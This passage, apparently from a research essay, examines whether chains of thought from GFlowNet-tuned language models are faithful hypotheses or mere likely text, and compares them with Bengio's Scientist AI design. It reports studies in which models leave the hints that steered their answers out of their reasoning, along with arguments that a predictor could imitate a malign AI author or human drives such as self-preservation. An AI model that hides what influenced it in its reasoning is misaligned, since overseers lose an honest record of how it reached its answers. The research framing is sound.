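$$\frac{\log p(Y \mid XZ) - \log p(Y \mid X)}{-\log p(Y \mid X)},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where $p(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of answering directly without a chain. It gives the share of the model's initial surprise at the answer that the chain removes. If GPT-J had given 9 a probability of 0.2 without a chain, "23 − 20 leaves 3, then 6 more." would score 68% and "The answer is 9." would score 93%, using the likelihoods from the original apple example. Peng and colleagues treat a disproportionately high score as a sign that the chain encodes the answer. For a fixed question and answer, the score rises with the likelihood, so the GFlowNet reward favors the same chains unless the prior holds them back.

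### When rationalized chains still help

A chain written with the answer as a hint can still contain useful steps. Fine-tuning on the chain makes all of its steps more probable, including those the model could have reached from the question alone. This helps most when the model has a lot to learn. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 79.6% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning. Chains written with the answer as a hint raised its score to 82.4%, but chains written without the answer raised it to 89.7%.

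Hints seem easiest to justify when a model can't produce any correct chain without them, as with STaR's failed questions, but they don't always help even then. When Lee and colleagues used hints only for problems that the model had failed, accuracy was still 4.0 points lower than with answer-blind chains alone. They found no penalty from hinted chains on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where a model can often pick an option without a long derivation. So better predictions after training on hinted chains don't show that the chains were faithful, or even that the model needed them.

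### Hints that chains leave out

A common way to test faithfulness is to add a misleading clue to the question and check whether the chain mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered answer options to bias GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 toward a particular choice. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models often picked that choice, wrote detailed arguments even for wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options.

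Models trained to reason at length have the same problem. Chen and colleagues (2025, a different group from LaTRO's) studied it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), they found that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful chains on standard benchmarks, without planted hints. Reasoning models were more faithful than others in that study, but not perfectly so.

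In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) added hints to questions from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark, and kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether the chain acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's chains did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. These two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to a particular training method.

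Jia and colleagues divide faithfulness into three requirements. The chain should contain enough information to determine the answer (sufficiency), include everything in the prompt that affects the answer (completeness), and influence the answer (necessity). An unmentioned hint violates completeness because some information goes from the prompt to the answer without passing through the chain.

Hu and colleagues' reward does not stop the scoring model from taking information directly from the question, because the likelihood $p_{LM}(Y \mid XZ)$ depends on both the question and the chain. In the extreme case, the model gives the right answer the same probability after every chain. The likelihood then cancels from Bayes' rule and the posterior over chains equals the prior, so a chain could score well without influencing the answer.

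Jia and colleagues tried to close the direct route from prompt to answer by changing how reinforcement learning updates the network. One method stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt during the update, and another leaves the computation unchanged but blocks the learning signal along those connections. Across arithmetic with hints, code repair and other mathematics problems, their methods made the models' use of shortcuts more visible in the chains.

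### Chains that someone has damaged

Another kind of experiment changes the chain and checks whether the answer changes too. As *Lie to Me* (2026) describes, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' chains short, inserted mistakes into them, and paraphrased them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that they also found models silently correcting errors, so that a chain with a wrong step still led to the right answer. Such a chain is predictive but not valid, and it omits the correction that the answer depended on.

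In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made the chain harder to bypass by removing the question before the model answered, so their reward depends on $p(Y \mid Z)$ instead of $p(Y \mid XZ)$. They compared this "Markovian" model with one trained the same way but allowed to see the question. The last column shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the Markovian model lost than the other model when they deleted, replaced or cut off parts of the chain.

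| Task | Accuracy, question visible | Accuracy, chain only | Extra loss from damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 78.6 | 79.9 | 25.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 43.3 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| GSM8K | 63.3 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 55.5 | 4.4 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 97.0 | 98.0 | −1.5 |

The extra losses show that the Markovian model depended more on its chain, at least outside addition. Part of this difference follows from the setup, because a model that can still see the question can recover when its chain is damaged. Viteri and colleagues claim that the chain is sufficient for the answer, but not that it shows how the network computed it, since the network could work out the answer while reading the question and only then write the chain.

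The bottleneck also doesn't prevent leakage, where the chain gives the answer without working it out. A chain consisting only of "The answer is 9." is sufficient, complete and necessary when the model has nothing else to read. *CASE* (2026) warns that making the chain alone determine the answer from the start can produce chains that simply reveal it. Viteri and colleagues found that other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, could also use the trained chains. This is good evidence against a secret code but doesn't rule out leakage, because GPT-2 can read a plainly stated answer too. Their printed arithmetic example is more reassuring, because the model listed the numbers and gave a wrong total before training, and added them correctly one at a time afterwards.

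Answers stated in the chain can distort damage tests in general. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that sensitivity to damage depends on where the chain states its answer, and that models follow a stated answer even when it conflicts with their own correct calculation. If editing the chain changes the model's answer, that may therefore show only that the model copied the chain's last line.

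### Comparing posterior sampling with reward maximization

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether training on the posterior produces more faithful chains than maximizing a reward. Viteri and colleagues used reinforcement learning for both of their models, so their comparison isolates the effect of the bottleneck. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning often made the reasoning of models that handle images and text less faithful as training continued, but there is no comparable result for models trained on the posterior.

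Researchers could run a direct test by training three copies of one model on the same questions, with the same starting chains and the same reward $R(Z) = p_{LM}(XZY)$. The first copy would use the GFlowNet loss, the second would maximize $\log R$, and the third would maximize $\log R$ plus the entropy bonus that gives it the same optimum as the GFlowNet. If the first and third differed, the cause would be the training procedure, since their targets are identical. The researchers would also need to compare the probability each sampler gives individual chains with those chains' rewards, because Hu and colleagues' arithmetic sampler probably ended up far from its target.

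The hint test in *CRoS* (2026) would suit this comparison. It takes open-ended questions that the model answers correctly on its own and adds hints suggesting wrong answers. When the model switches to the hinted answer, the test counts how often its chain acknowledges the hint. The researchers should test all three copies on the same questions, at similar levels of accuracy, and report how often each copy switches, because a copy that rarely follows hints would leave only a few unusual cases to count.

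Hu and colleagues' setup allows an additional check because the sampler writes the chain and the fixed scoring model gives the answer. Once the chain is written, the researchers could delete the hint from the scoring model's input. If the answer then changed back, the hint had been reaching the scoring model directly. If it didn't, the chain was carrying the hint's influence, whether or not it mentioned the hint. A separate damage test could change a middle step and remove every explicit statement of the final answer, so that copying the last line wouldn't be mistaken for reasoning.

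Suppose the original model mentions a hint in 40% of its chains, and mentioning it doesn't change the likelihood of the correct answer. By Bayes' rule, the first copy would also mention the hint in 40% of its chains if it sampled exactly from the posterior. A model trained to maximize reward would instead produce only the chain with the highest reward, which would probably be short and leave out the hint.

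## Hypothesis or utterance: what a chain is when one network writes everything

Suppose a sampler writes one chain in 60% of its samples. Whether that means the chain has a 60% chance of being right depends on what the sampler's probabilities measure. Hu and colleagues call X a cause or a question, Z a mechanism or a reasoning chain, and Y an effect or an answer. Causes, mechanisms and effects belong to the world, and a hypothesis about them can be right or wrong, whereas questions, reasoning chains and answers are pieces of text. Hu and colleagues call expressing reasoning in language "inference over language", which suits the terms for text, but they don't explain when a result about text also holds for the world.

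### Three premises about text

Hu and colleagues don't make the following argument, which combines points from several sources. It has three premises:

1. The prior, $p_{LM}(Z \mid X)$, is the probability that the passage Z comes next in a text that begins with X. Pretraining fits it to what people have written, so it is high for passages that people tend to write, whether or not they are true.
2. The likelihood, $p_{LM}(Y \mid XZ)$, is the same kind of quantity. It is the probability that the words of Y come next, which can differ from the probability that the event they describe would happen if Z were true.
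3. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result. It adds no information from outside the text.

The exact posterior is therefore a distribution over passages that could come between X and Y. A distribution over states of the world would need a prior for how often each state occurs and a likelihood for what each state causes.

In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) write $p(z)$ for how often a text occurs and $p([\![z]\!])$ for the probability that it is true. The double brackets stand for the set of possible worlds in which all the text's sentences hold. Hu and colleagues' reward contains only the first kind of probability.

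"The seller paid for the review" and "The cream contains a healing ingredient" could both be true, so each could have a 90% probability of being true. But when they are used as chains, only one can fill the gap in each sample, so their shares of the samples can't add up to more than 100%.

A sampler also splits its probability among "The seller paid for the review", "Someone bought this review" and every other wording of the same claim. Adding up the probabilities of these wordings would fix this, but the total would still be the probability that a passage makes the claim, not that the claim is true.

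### A cream that cures eczema

Suppose X is "A new skin cream went on sale." and Y is a customer's review, "This cream cured my eczema." One chain between them is "It contains a healing ingredient." Another is "The seller paid for the review."

The first chain reads naturally in that position because shops and satisfied customers often write such things, and it leads smoothly into the praise. Sellers who buy reviews have good reason not to mention the payment, and a text that does mention it would probably go on to expose the review rather than repeat its claim in the first person.

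Whether the sentences are true depends on other facts. Suppose that 2% of such creams contain an ingredient that works on eczema, and that sellers pay for reviews of 20% of creams, whether or not the cream works. A review like this one appears for half of the creams with paid reviews, for 40% of the creams that work and have no paid reviews, and for 5% of the rest. Bayes' rule gives the last column below. The numbers are invented, and the shares are calculated as if these were the only two chains.

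| Chain | Prior as text | Likelihood as text | Share of samples | Probability of being true, given the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It contains a healing ingredient." | 0.0200 | 0.010 | 99% | 6% |
| "The seller paid for the review." | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 1% | 69% |

The sampler in this example matches its target exactly, but the target represents what someone would write here, not how much to trust the cream. This matters because Hu and colleagues suggest drawing several samples from a GFlowNet to measure epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. Here the samples would agree almost completely, but only because product pages tend to sound alike. It would be a bad mistake to read that agreement as 99% confidence in the cream.

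Changing X can also change the result. If X is "Investigators asked why the cream had so many rave reviews.", the passage about the payment could easily become the likelier one. The investigators' question is some evidence of a problem, but much of the change would occur because the text is now a different kind of document.

Anyone with an open model could measure the two text columns by scoring a few sentences. Comparing the result with reality would be harder, because it would require reviews whose origins someone had established independently.

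This example depends on a distinction Bengio draws in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred internally.) He points out that somebody may write a sentence for a reason other than its being true, such as the writer's intentions.

### What truthful writers reveal

One reply is that people usually write to tell others something they believe, so a model of what they write is indirectly a model of the world. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen worked out a precise version of this idea. They treat each text as the work of a writer with some set of beliefs, $w$, which the training data doesn't record. Applied to a gap between X and Y, their model implies

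$$p(Z \mid X, Y) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid X, Y)\; p(Z \mid X, Y, w).$$

The first factor is the probability that a writer with beliefs $w$ produced a text with this beginning and ending. It is a posterior over hypotheses, though the hypotheses are about what the writer believes. The second factor is how often such a writer would put Z in the gap. It depends on what the writer chooses to say, and this is where hypotheses and utterances get mixed.

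Merrill and colleagues prove that text probabilities can still contain information about meaning. Sentence A entails sentence B if B is true whenever A is. In their simplest case, a speaker picks at random from all the sentences that are true according to the speaker's beliefs. A then entails B exactly when the speaker is as likely to follow A with B as to repeat A.

Anyone who believes "John has at least two cats" also believes "John has a cat", so the second sentence is as likely to follow the first as the first is to be repeated. Some of these speakers believe "John has at least three cats" is false, so it follows less often.

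A more realistic speaker weighs how much a sentence tells the listener against how much effort it takes to say. For such speakers, a sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\top)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\top)},$$

where $\top$ marks the end of the text. In other words, $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it is after itself. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing this with raw counts would take about 10 billion sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10 million times as many for ten-word ones.

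The proof assumes that speakers say what they believe, an assumption that fails for a paid reviewer. Merrill and colleagues note that even sincere beliefs can be false, so the proof shows how to recover which statements follow from which, but not which are true.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the rule on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They computed the logarithm of the ratio of the equation's left side to its right side. In theory, this score is close to zero when the first sentence entails the second and higher when it doesn't.

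The score separated the two groups well above chance, though not perfectly, and better language models generally separated them better. But on the broad benchmarks, the score was higher for entailment, the opposite of what the theory predicted. The predicted direction held only in some special cases, such as sentences that differ in "and" or "or".

Merrill, Wu and colleagues think this is because people are more redundant than the theory assumes. In one collection of news articles, 1.88% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them, and in Wikipedia 0.24% did. They estimate that a speaker who avoids redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about 0.005% of the time. They identify explanations as one kind of redundancy.

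Chains of thought depend on writers being redundant, because a writer who avoided all redundancy would never show any working. Every step of a valid derivation follows from the question, so "23 − 20 leaves 3" gives a perfect reasoner no new information.

This first reply is therefore most convincing for textbooks, worked solutions and other texts in which people honestly explain their reasons. It is much weaker where the people who know the real cause keep quiet about it. The GFlowNet reward also uses the raw probability of a passage, whereas the entailment test compares four probabilities. Researchers needed experiments to find out whether a high or a low score on that test indicates entailment.

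*Conditioning Predictive Models* supports the reply in a different way. It compares a model's training text to footage from a set of cameras. To predict what the cameras will show next, a model has to infer the hidden state of the world they film. People's writing depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor has to model both the writer and those surroundings.

A network like this might well have inferred that the seller paid for the review, but users can condition it only on observations, and it returns only more observations. In an example that *Conditioning Predictive Models* borrows from earlier work, a thief steals a diamond from a vault and puts a screen in front of the camera, so the footage still shows the diamond. A sampled chain is like another frame of that footage, and it may not mention the payment even if the network inferred it.

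### Checks from outside the text

A second reply is that a calculator or verifier makes the score depend on more than people's writing habits. The calculator completes "9 + 4 =" with 13, even if 14 were the more common continuation. But the calculator doesn't affect which sums the sampler writes, so a chain of correct sums can still leave out a number.

With a verifier, the evidence is that the final answer is correct, rather than that certain words appear. But a chain that reaches the correct answer through false statements usually still passes.

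In the eczema example, both chains explain the same review, so a program that checks only whether a chain leads to that review would pass both. Choosing between them would require evidence that fits one and not the other, such as a chemical analysis of the cream or the seller's payment records. The second reply therefore holds only for the part of a chain that the outside check covers. That is usually just the last line, though it could be every line of a computer-checked proof.

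### One set of weights, two jobs

A third reply is that a network's role depends on its training target and its inputs, so sharing weights doesn't matter. Hu and colleagues trained their samplers with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The sampler and the scoring model can therefore share almost all their weights while doing different jobs.

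This reply is right about weights. Two unrelated networks would still produce utterances if one scored the other's passages by how likely people are to write them. A single network could handle hypotheses if it were trained to predict whether statements are true.

Hu and colleagues note that their formalism applies to other latent objects, including sets of natural-language statements, as long as one has a model for the likelihood. If the prior measured how often statements are true, and the likelihood measured what follows when they are, the same GFlowNet loss would sample hypotheses. But the three premises are about what the probabilities measure, so the reply doesn't answer them.

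Sharing weights also causes practical problems. If a pretrained model gives high probability to a false claim about a remedy, the sampler starts out with the same error and the scoring model rewards it. Bengio and Hu warned that a single large network can learn an overcomplicated model of the world.

### Five questions about a chain

"Hypothesis" and "utterance" each combine several properties that don't always go together. The following questions are one way to separate them, though they are not an established test:

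1. Can the string be true or false?
2. What evidence conditions it?
3. What scores it?
4. Does anything assess its truth?
5. What happens to it afterwards?

The table applies them to the main kinds of chain. The verifier row describes methods like FlowRL, and the last row describes Latent Thought Flow.

| Kind of chain | True or false? | Evidence | Score | Truth assessed? | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
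| Missing sentence in a story | Only within the story | The text on both sides of the gap | Probability of the whole passage as text | No | Someone reads it |
| Reason for a review's label, from $q(Z \mid X)$ | Usually | The review, plus the correct label during training | Probability of review, reason and label as text | No | The scoring model reads it and picks a label |
| Arithmetic with a calculator | Yes, for completed sums | The problem and the calculator's results, plus the correct answer during training | Probability of problem, chain and answer as text | The calculator guarantees each sum, but nothing checks the choice of sums | The calculator runs parts of it, and the scoring model reads the rest |
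| Verifier-trained chain | Most of its statements | The question, plus the verifier's result during training | Probability under the original model, multiplied by a factor for correctness | Only the final answer | The same network continues from it to an answer |
| Continuous thoughts | No | The question, plus the correct answer during training | Correctness and the answer's probability, with a length penalty | No | The same network reads the vectors |

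The argument about text doesn't count against the story task. A made-up story has no facts outside the text for the missing sentence to get wrong, so the user wants a sentence that would naturally appear there. The distinction doesn't apply to continuous thoughts for a different reason, which is that a vector can carry information about the world, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer does, without stating anything that could be false.

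The other three kinds of chain consist mostly of statements that, like hypotheses, can be true or false, such as describing a review as "based on facts". Yet none of their scores measures whether the intermediate statements are true. The verifier checks only the final answer, and the calculator ensures that the sums are correct but not that they are the right sums to do. A chain can therefore state a hypothesis while its probability is still only the probability that the model writes those words.

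How much this matters depends on the fifth question. Someone who reads "The seller paid for the review" and looks for payment records is treating the sentence as a hypothesis, however the sampler came to write it. A scientist can get a good idea from a novel, but she wouldn't judge how likely it is to be true by how often it appears in novels. The same caution applies to how often a sampler writes a sentence.

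### Thoughts that are also actions

The calculator chains also differ from the rest because a step such as "9 + 4 =" is both reasoning and a command that a program carries out. Hu and colleagues describe the task as learning to plan with a limited tool.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that agency depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. Affordances are roughly what a system can do. By this standard, a calculator that adds or subtracts two numbers contributes very little to agency, because it changes nothing outside the chain. A tool that sends messages or spends money would contribute much more.

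The same posterior can also mean something different when chains contain actions, though the equations don't change. Sampling Z is explanation if Y has already happened and Z is its possible cause, and planning if Y is an outcome someone wants and Z is a series of actions.

Diversity also becomes riskier when a program executes the commands in a chain. If 7% of sampled chains contain a harmful command, the harm happens in 7% of runs, whereas a strange hypothesis sampled that often would only be text. Hu and colleagues drew ten chains per problem and combined the answers. This is safe with a calculator, but with a tool that places orders, it could result in ten orders.

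### The author behind the chain

Longer chains often sound like someone thinking aloud. If a deliberating author would probably write such a passage, it may also reflect what that author wants.

Some AI safety researchers describe a network trained to predict text as a simulator. They compare the network to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to objects that obey those laws. On this view, any goals a character has belong to the character rather than to the network, because the network can just as well produce a character with the opposite goals.

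*Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly accepts that a predictor can be steered toward very different aims. It rejects the narrower idea that a language model simulates only one author at a time, because predicting the author also requires predicting the author's surroundings. But it argues that if language models are predictors, trusting their step-by-step reasoning still means trusting the reasoner they predict.

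On this account, a chain of thought helps in two ways. It breaks a hard prediction into easier ones, which gives the model more computation, and it makes the model more likely to predict what a good reasoner would write. The second effect becomes risky as AI systems get better at reasoning than people, because good reasoning is then evidence that an AI wrote the text, and that AI could be malign.

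*Conditioning Predictive Models* makes this argument about prompts, but it seems to apply even more directly to posterior sampling, which conditions on a correct answer. Suppose that a model treats 95% of texts like X as written by people and 5% as written by AI systems. On a hard question, people reach the correct answer 2% of the time and AI systems 60% of the time. Given a correct answer, the probability of an AI author rises from 5% to 61%. On an easy question, where the success rates are 90% and 99%, it rises only to about 5.5%. (These numbers are also invented.)

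The remedy in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is to condition the model to predict a human reasoner. That would limit the model to tasks that people could do, and people's ways of breaking up a problem may not suit a network with different strengths. Hu and colleagues' reward doesn't specify an author, but adding a line about the author to X would be a simple way to do so.

One reason to doubt that an author's goals carry over into chains like Hu and colleagues' is that most of their chains are too short to contain any deliberation. A list of sums or a five-token reason for a label leaves little room for an author's aims.

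Predicting a goal is also different from having one. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. That exception matters once chains can call tools, because a command that a program runs has the same effect whether the goal behind it belongs to a character in the text or to the network.

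Bengio is less reassured by the difference between predicting goals and having them. He names reinforcement learning and the imitation of people during pretraining as two sources of goals that nobody chose. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that learning to imitate what people write plausibly leads to imitating human drives, such as self-preservation. They present this as a plausible cause of misalignment, not a measured one.

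Each source has a counterpart in Hu and colleagues' reward. The prior favors chains that resemble human writing, and the likelihood favors chains that lead to a chosen result. If training reached its target exactly, the sampler would still be a predictor, specifically of text that comes before a correct answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way of conditioning a predictor, but models trained on human feedback may no longer be best described as predictors. The same doubt applies to a GFlowNet sampler whose training stops far from its target.

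The eczema example suggests that an author's goals can affect a chain even when nobody in it is deliberating. "It contains a healing ingredient" expresses no wish or plan, but it is a likely passage partly because sellers write such things to sell creams. The seller's interest can therefore influence which explanation the network samples, even if the network has no interest in selling creams.

Researchers could test for this by keeping X and Y fixed and adding a line that names the author as the seller, a customer or a consumer journalist. They could then count how often the sampled chains mention each cause. A change in tone would be harmless, but if the payment appeared only in the journalist's chains, the choice of author would have determined which explanations the sampler could produce.

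## Separating the proposer of explanations from the judge of their truth

In the eczema example, a sampler trained on text wrote "It contains a healing ingredient" in 99% of its samples, although the sentence had only a 6% chance of being true. Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to keep these two numbers separate. Its Explainer proposes statements, and its Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes the design. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop it, released the paper in July 2026.

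### From web pages to statements

The Predictor, written Q, works with statements that are either true or false. "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'" is such a statement, although "Hello!" by itself is not. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives a sentence about rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and outputs a probability of 0.05.

The first stage, contextualization, turns raw sources into such statements. Most become communication acts, which record that a named source said something at a certain place and time, without asserting that it was true. The eczema review might become "A customer wrote on the shop's website on 3 May 2026: 'This cream cured my eczema.'" That record is true even if the review is a lie. Factual syntax is for statements about the world, such as direct measurements, the output of executed programs and proven results. It is also used for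 hypotheses whose truth the Predictor has to estimate.

Training aims at the posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is its context and $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ records. The prior $P_0$ covers causal models, which are programs that describe how some facts about the world depend on others, and it might favor shorter programs. The likelihood is the probability that these records would exist if a given causal model were correct. Both therefore concern the world, whereas in Hu and colleagues' reward both concern text.

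This posterior is much harder to compute with. Hu and colleagues' scoring model can compute any chain's reward in a single pass, but nobody has a program that computes the prior probability of every causal theory expressible in English. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that only the posterior minimizes, but don't give a complete one. As an early implementation of this target, they cite a 2022 paper in which Deleu and colleagues used a GFlowNet to sample causal graphs.

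### How the two components work together

Given a query, the Explainer proposes a small set of latent statements that might help answer it. Bengio and colleagues compare these to chains of thought, citing Hu and colleagues' paper. The Predictor samples a truth value for each statement from its own probabilities, then estimates the answer given those values. Repeating this and averaging the results gives

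$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(y \mid x, z_k), \qquad z_k \sim Q(z \mid x),$$

where $z_k$ is one set of sampled truth values. The Predictor can also answer directly, which is faster. Bengio and colleagues expect the slower method to help with questions such as whether a mathematical conjecture is true, where a sketch of a proof can justify more confidence than a first impression.

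Suppose someone asks whether the cream will heal the next customer's eczema. The probability is 70% if the cream contains a healing ingredient and 10% if it doesn't. The Predictor assigns a 6% probability to the cream containing one, so the weighted average is about 14%. If we instead weighted the two cases by how often the text sampler generated each chain, the answer would be 69%.

If the Predictor's probabilities are perfectly consistent, the Explainer's choice of statements has no such effect, because averaging over the truth values of any set of statements gives the same answer by the law of total probability. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Explainer a generator and the Predictor an estimator, therefore don't hold the generator to the same safety standards as the estimator. They compare the pair to provers and verifiers in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier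 can benefit from the advice of a powerful but untrusted prover.

But a real network's probabilities won't be perfectly consistent. If the Predictor gave an answer of 14% after one set of statements and 30% after another, an Explainer that always proposed the second set would more than double the answer without making a false claim. So the looser standards for the Explainer are safe only if the Predictor is consistent enough.

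### Why truth can't be the proposer's reward

One might try to train the Explainer with Hu and colleagues' reward after replacing the text probabilities with probabilities of truth. But that would favor truisms. The next table uses the invented figures from the eczema example:

| Statement | Probability before the review | Probability of the review if true | Product | Probability of the review if false |
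|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The seller paid for the review." | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.06 |
| "The cream contains a healing ingredient." | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.008 | 0.14 |
| "Two plus two is four." | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.146 | – |

The arithmetic fact has the highest product because it is certainly true and leaves the probability of the review unchanged. A prior that measures truth doesn't prevent this. A prior that measures how likely text is to be written does, because hardly anyone would write "Two plus two is four" between a mention of a new cream and a review of it.

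The Explainer therefore needs a score for relevance, such as how much the probability of the review depends on whether a statement is true. Payment raises that probability from 6% to 50%, and a healing ingredient raises it from 14% to 42%. Bengio and colleagues say the Explainer should propose the most relevant statements, but they don't specify a loss for training it.

### The Flat Earth example

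Bengio and colleagues illustrate contextualization with a claim from the Flat Earth Society's 2025 FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset records only that the society made this claim. The claim itself becomes a hypothesis in factual syntax, and Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to give it a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

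One measurement wouldn't be enough to reject the hypothesis that the Earth is a flat disc accelerating upward. A dropped ball and the floor approach each other at the same rate whether gravity pulls the ball down or the floor accelerates up. But gravity is slightly stronger at the poles than at the equator, which counts against the hypothesis because a rigid disc would give the same reading everywhere. The society's FAQ is hardly evidence in its favor, because the society would presumably publish the same FAQ whether or not the Earth was flat.

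Fornasiere and colleagues consider what would happen if people flooded the internet with text stating that the Earth is flat. With ordinary training, every copy would make a language model more likely to repeat the claim. If the dataset were contextualized, the Predictor would learn more about the people who make the claim from each copy, but wouldn't necessarily assign the claim itself a higher probability.

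Labeling the sources doesn't guarantee this result. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds against a flat Earth at a billion to one. If the Predictor treated each page claiming the Earth is flat as independent evidence, 1% more likely to appear if the claim were true, about 2,100 pages would bring the odds to even. To avoid this, the Predictor has to learn that the pages' authors copy one another, or that they would write the same thing whether or not it was true. The labels include authors, venues and dates, which could help it learn this.

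### Why every claim comes with a hypothesis

Whenever a query involves someone's claim that X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its latent statements. Otherwise, it could explain claims using only other claims, for example by proposing that a reviewer was repeating an advertisement. The Predictor might then learn a lot about what people write but get little practice judging whether it is true. Outside mathematics and science, the data would contain few examples of factual syntax.

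A simple model shows how the rule provides that practice. Let $t$ be the Predictor's probability that X is true. Let $a$ be the probability that someone makes the claim if it is true, and $b$ the probability that they make it if it is false. The probability of seeing the claim is

$$p = t\,a + (1-t)\,b.$$

Training raises the probability of claims in the dataset. In this model, that raises $t$ if $a > b$ and lowers it if $a < b$. If people would make the claim equally often whether or not it was true, $t$ doesn't change. Bengio and colleagues don't give this equation, but they argue that the latent variable provides a training signal about truth that would be missing if the Predictor learned only from observed statements.

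But the equation doesn't require $t$ to mean truth. It could come to mean "experts would agree with X", which also predicts what people write. An audience member asked Bengio after his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* which part of the plan might be hardest. He named this kind of change in meaning and said he could not completely rule it out.

Bengio and colleagues reply that each statement has to fit a lot of evidence, including paraphrases, translations, contradictory claims and measurements. A single fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can explain what many chemists wrote. A model that used a distorted meaning would need a more complicated explanation for the same evidence. They treat this as an assumption to test experimentally, for example by comparing the Predictor's answers to the same claim in factual syntax and as a communication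 act.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers limited support. It used a toy world where every subject had one correct attribute. Each training example listed two subjects with their attributes, and some examples contained random errors. An error in the first pair made an error in the second more likely, so a language model could predict the second attribute better by inferring whether the example was truthful. But real misconceptions are often shared by many people rather than random, so a variable that meant "what people usually say" might predict them just as well as one that meant "true".

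### What changes from GFlowNet-tuned chains

| | Hu and colleagues' chains | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the sampler writes | Free text | Statements that can be true or false |
| What the probabilities measure | How likely a passage is as text | How likely each statement is to be true |
| What gives an explanation its weight | How often the sampler writes it | The Predictor's probability that it is true |
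| How the system reaches an answer | The scoring model continues from each chain | The Predictor averages over truth values |
| Initial weights | A pretrained language model | Random, for the Predictor |

Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to learn only from contextualized data, so they don't start it from a pretrained language model. Ordinary text mixes facts and claims without labeling them, so a pretrained model would already have learned to imitate both. Fornasiere and colleagues add that a randomly initialized network has no coherent goals.

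Without the pretrained knowledge that Hu and colleagues' sampler starts with, the Predictor would have to learn both language and facts about the world from the contextualized dataset. Bengio and colleagues argue that this dataset keeps all the information needed to predict text. "The customer's next sentence is 'It contains a healing ingredient.'" and "The cream contains a healing ingredient." would be two queries with different probabilities. They haven't shown that existing methods can train such a Predictor, and they suggest fine-tuning a pretrained model as an experiment.

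An earlier version of the design also had two components. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, a world model generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate probabilities. The theories can include unobserved causes, and users can ask how probable those causes are.

The 2026 version makes the proposer less important. The Predictor can answer without the Explainer, which Bengio and colleagues call "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". Knowledge about the world is now in the Predictor's weights, where nobody can read it directly. Fornasiere and colleagues expect the Explainer's statements to reveal parts of this knowledge, and they eventually want to add a full causal world model. Adding one would bring the design closer to the separation between world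 model and inference machine that Bengio and Hu called for in 2023.

### Rewards and consequences

Bengio is concerned about goals acquired through reinforcement learning, which raises the question of whether it would be safe to train an Explainer or a Predictor by reward, as Hu and colleagues train their sampler.

The design has a rule called consequence invariance, which forbids any training signal that favors a Predictor because of the effects, real or predicted, of using its answers. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then throws the game. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its forecasts after release could similarly learn to make its own forecasts come true.

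Rewards based only on fixed data don't create this incentive. Hu and colleagues' reward depends on a chain, a frozen model, and a stored question and answer. Nobody acts on the chain during training, so it can't get a higher reward by changing the world. The sampler learns from its own outputs, but the rule concerns outputs that people use. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also describes training that rewards the system for how well its hypotheses explain the data.

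The table applies the rule to several training signals. Bengio and colleagues explicitly object to training on human approval and to choosing a version based on the errors it makes after release.

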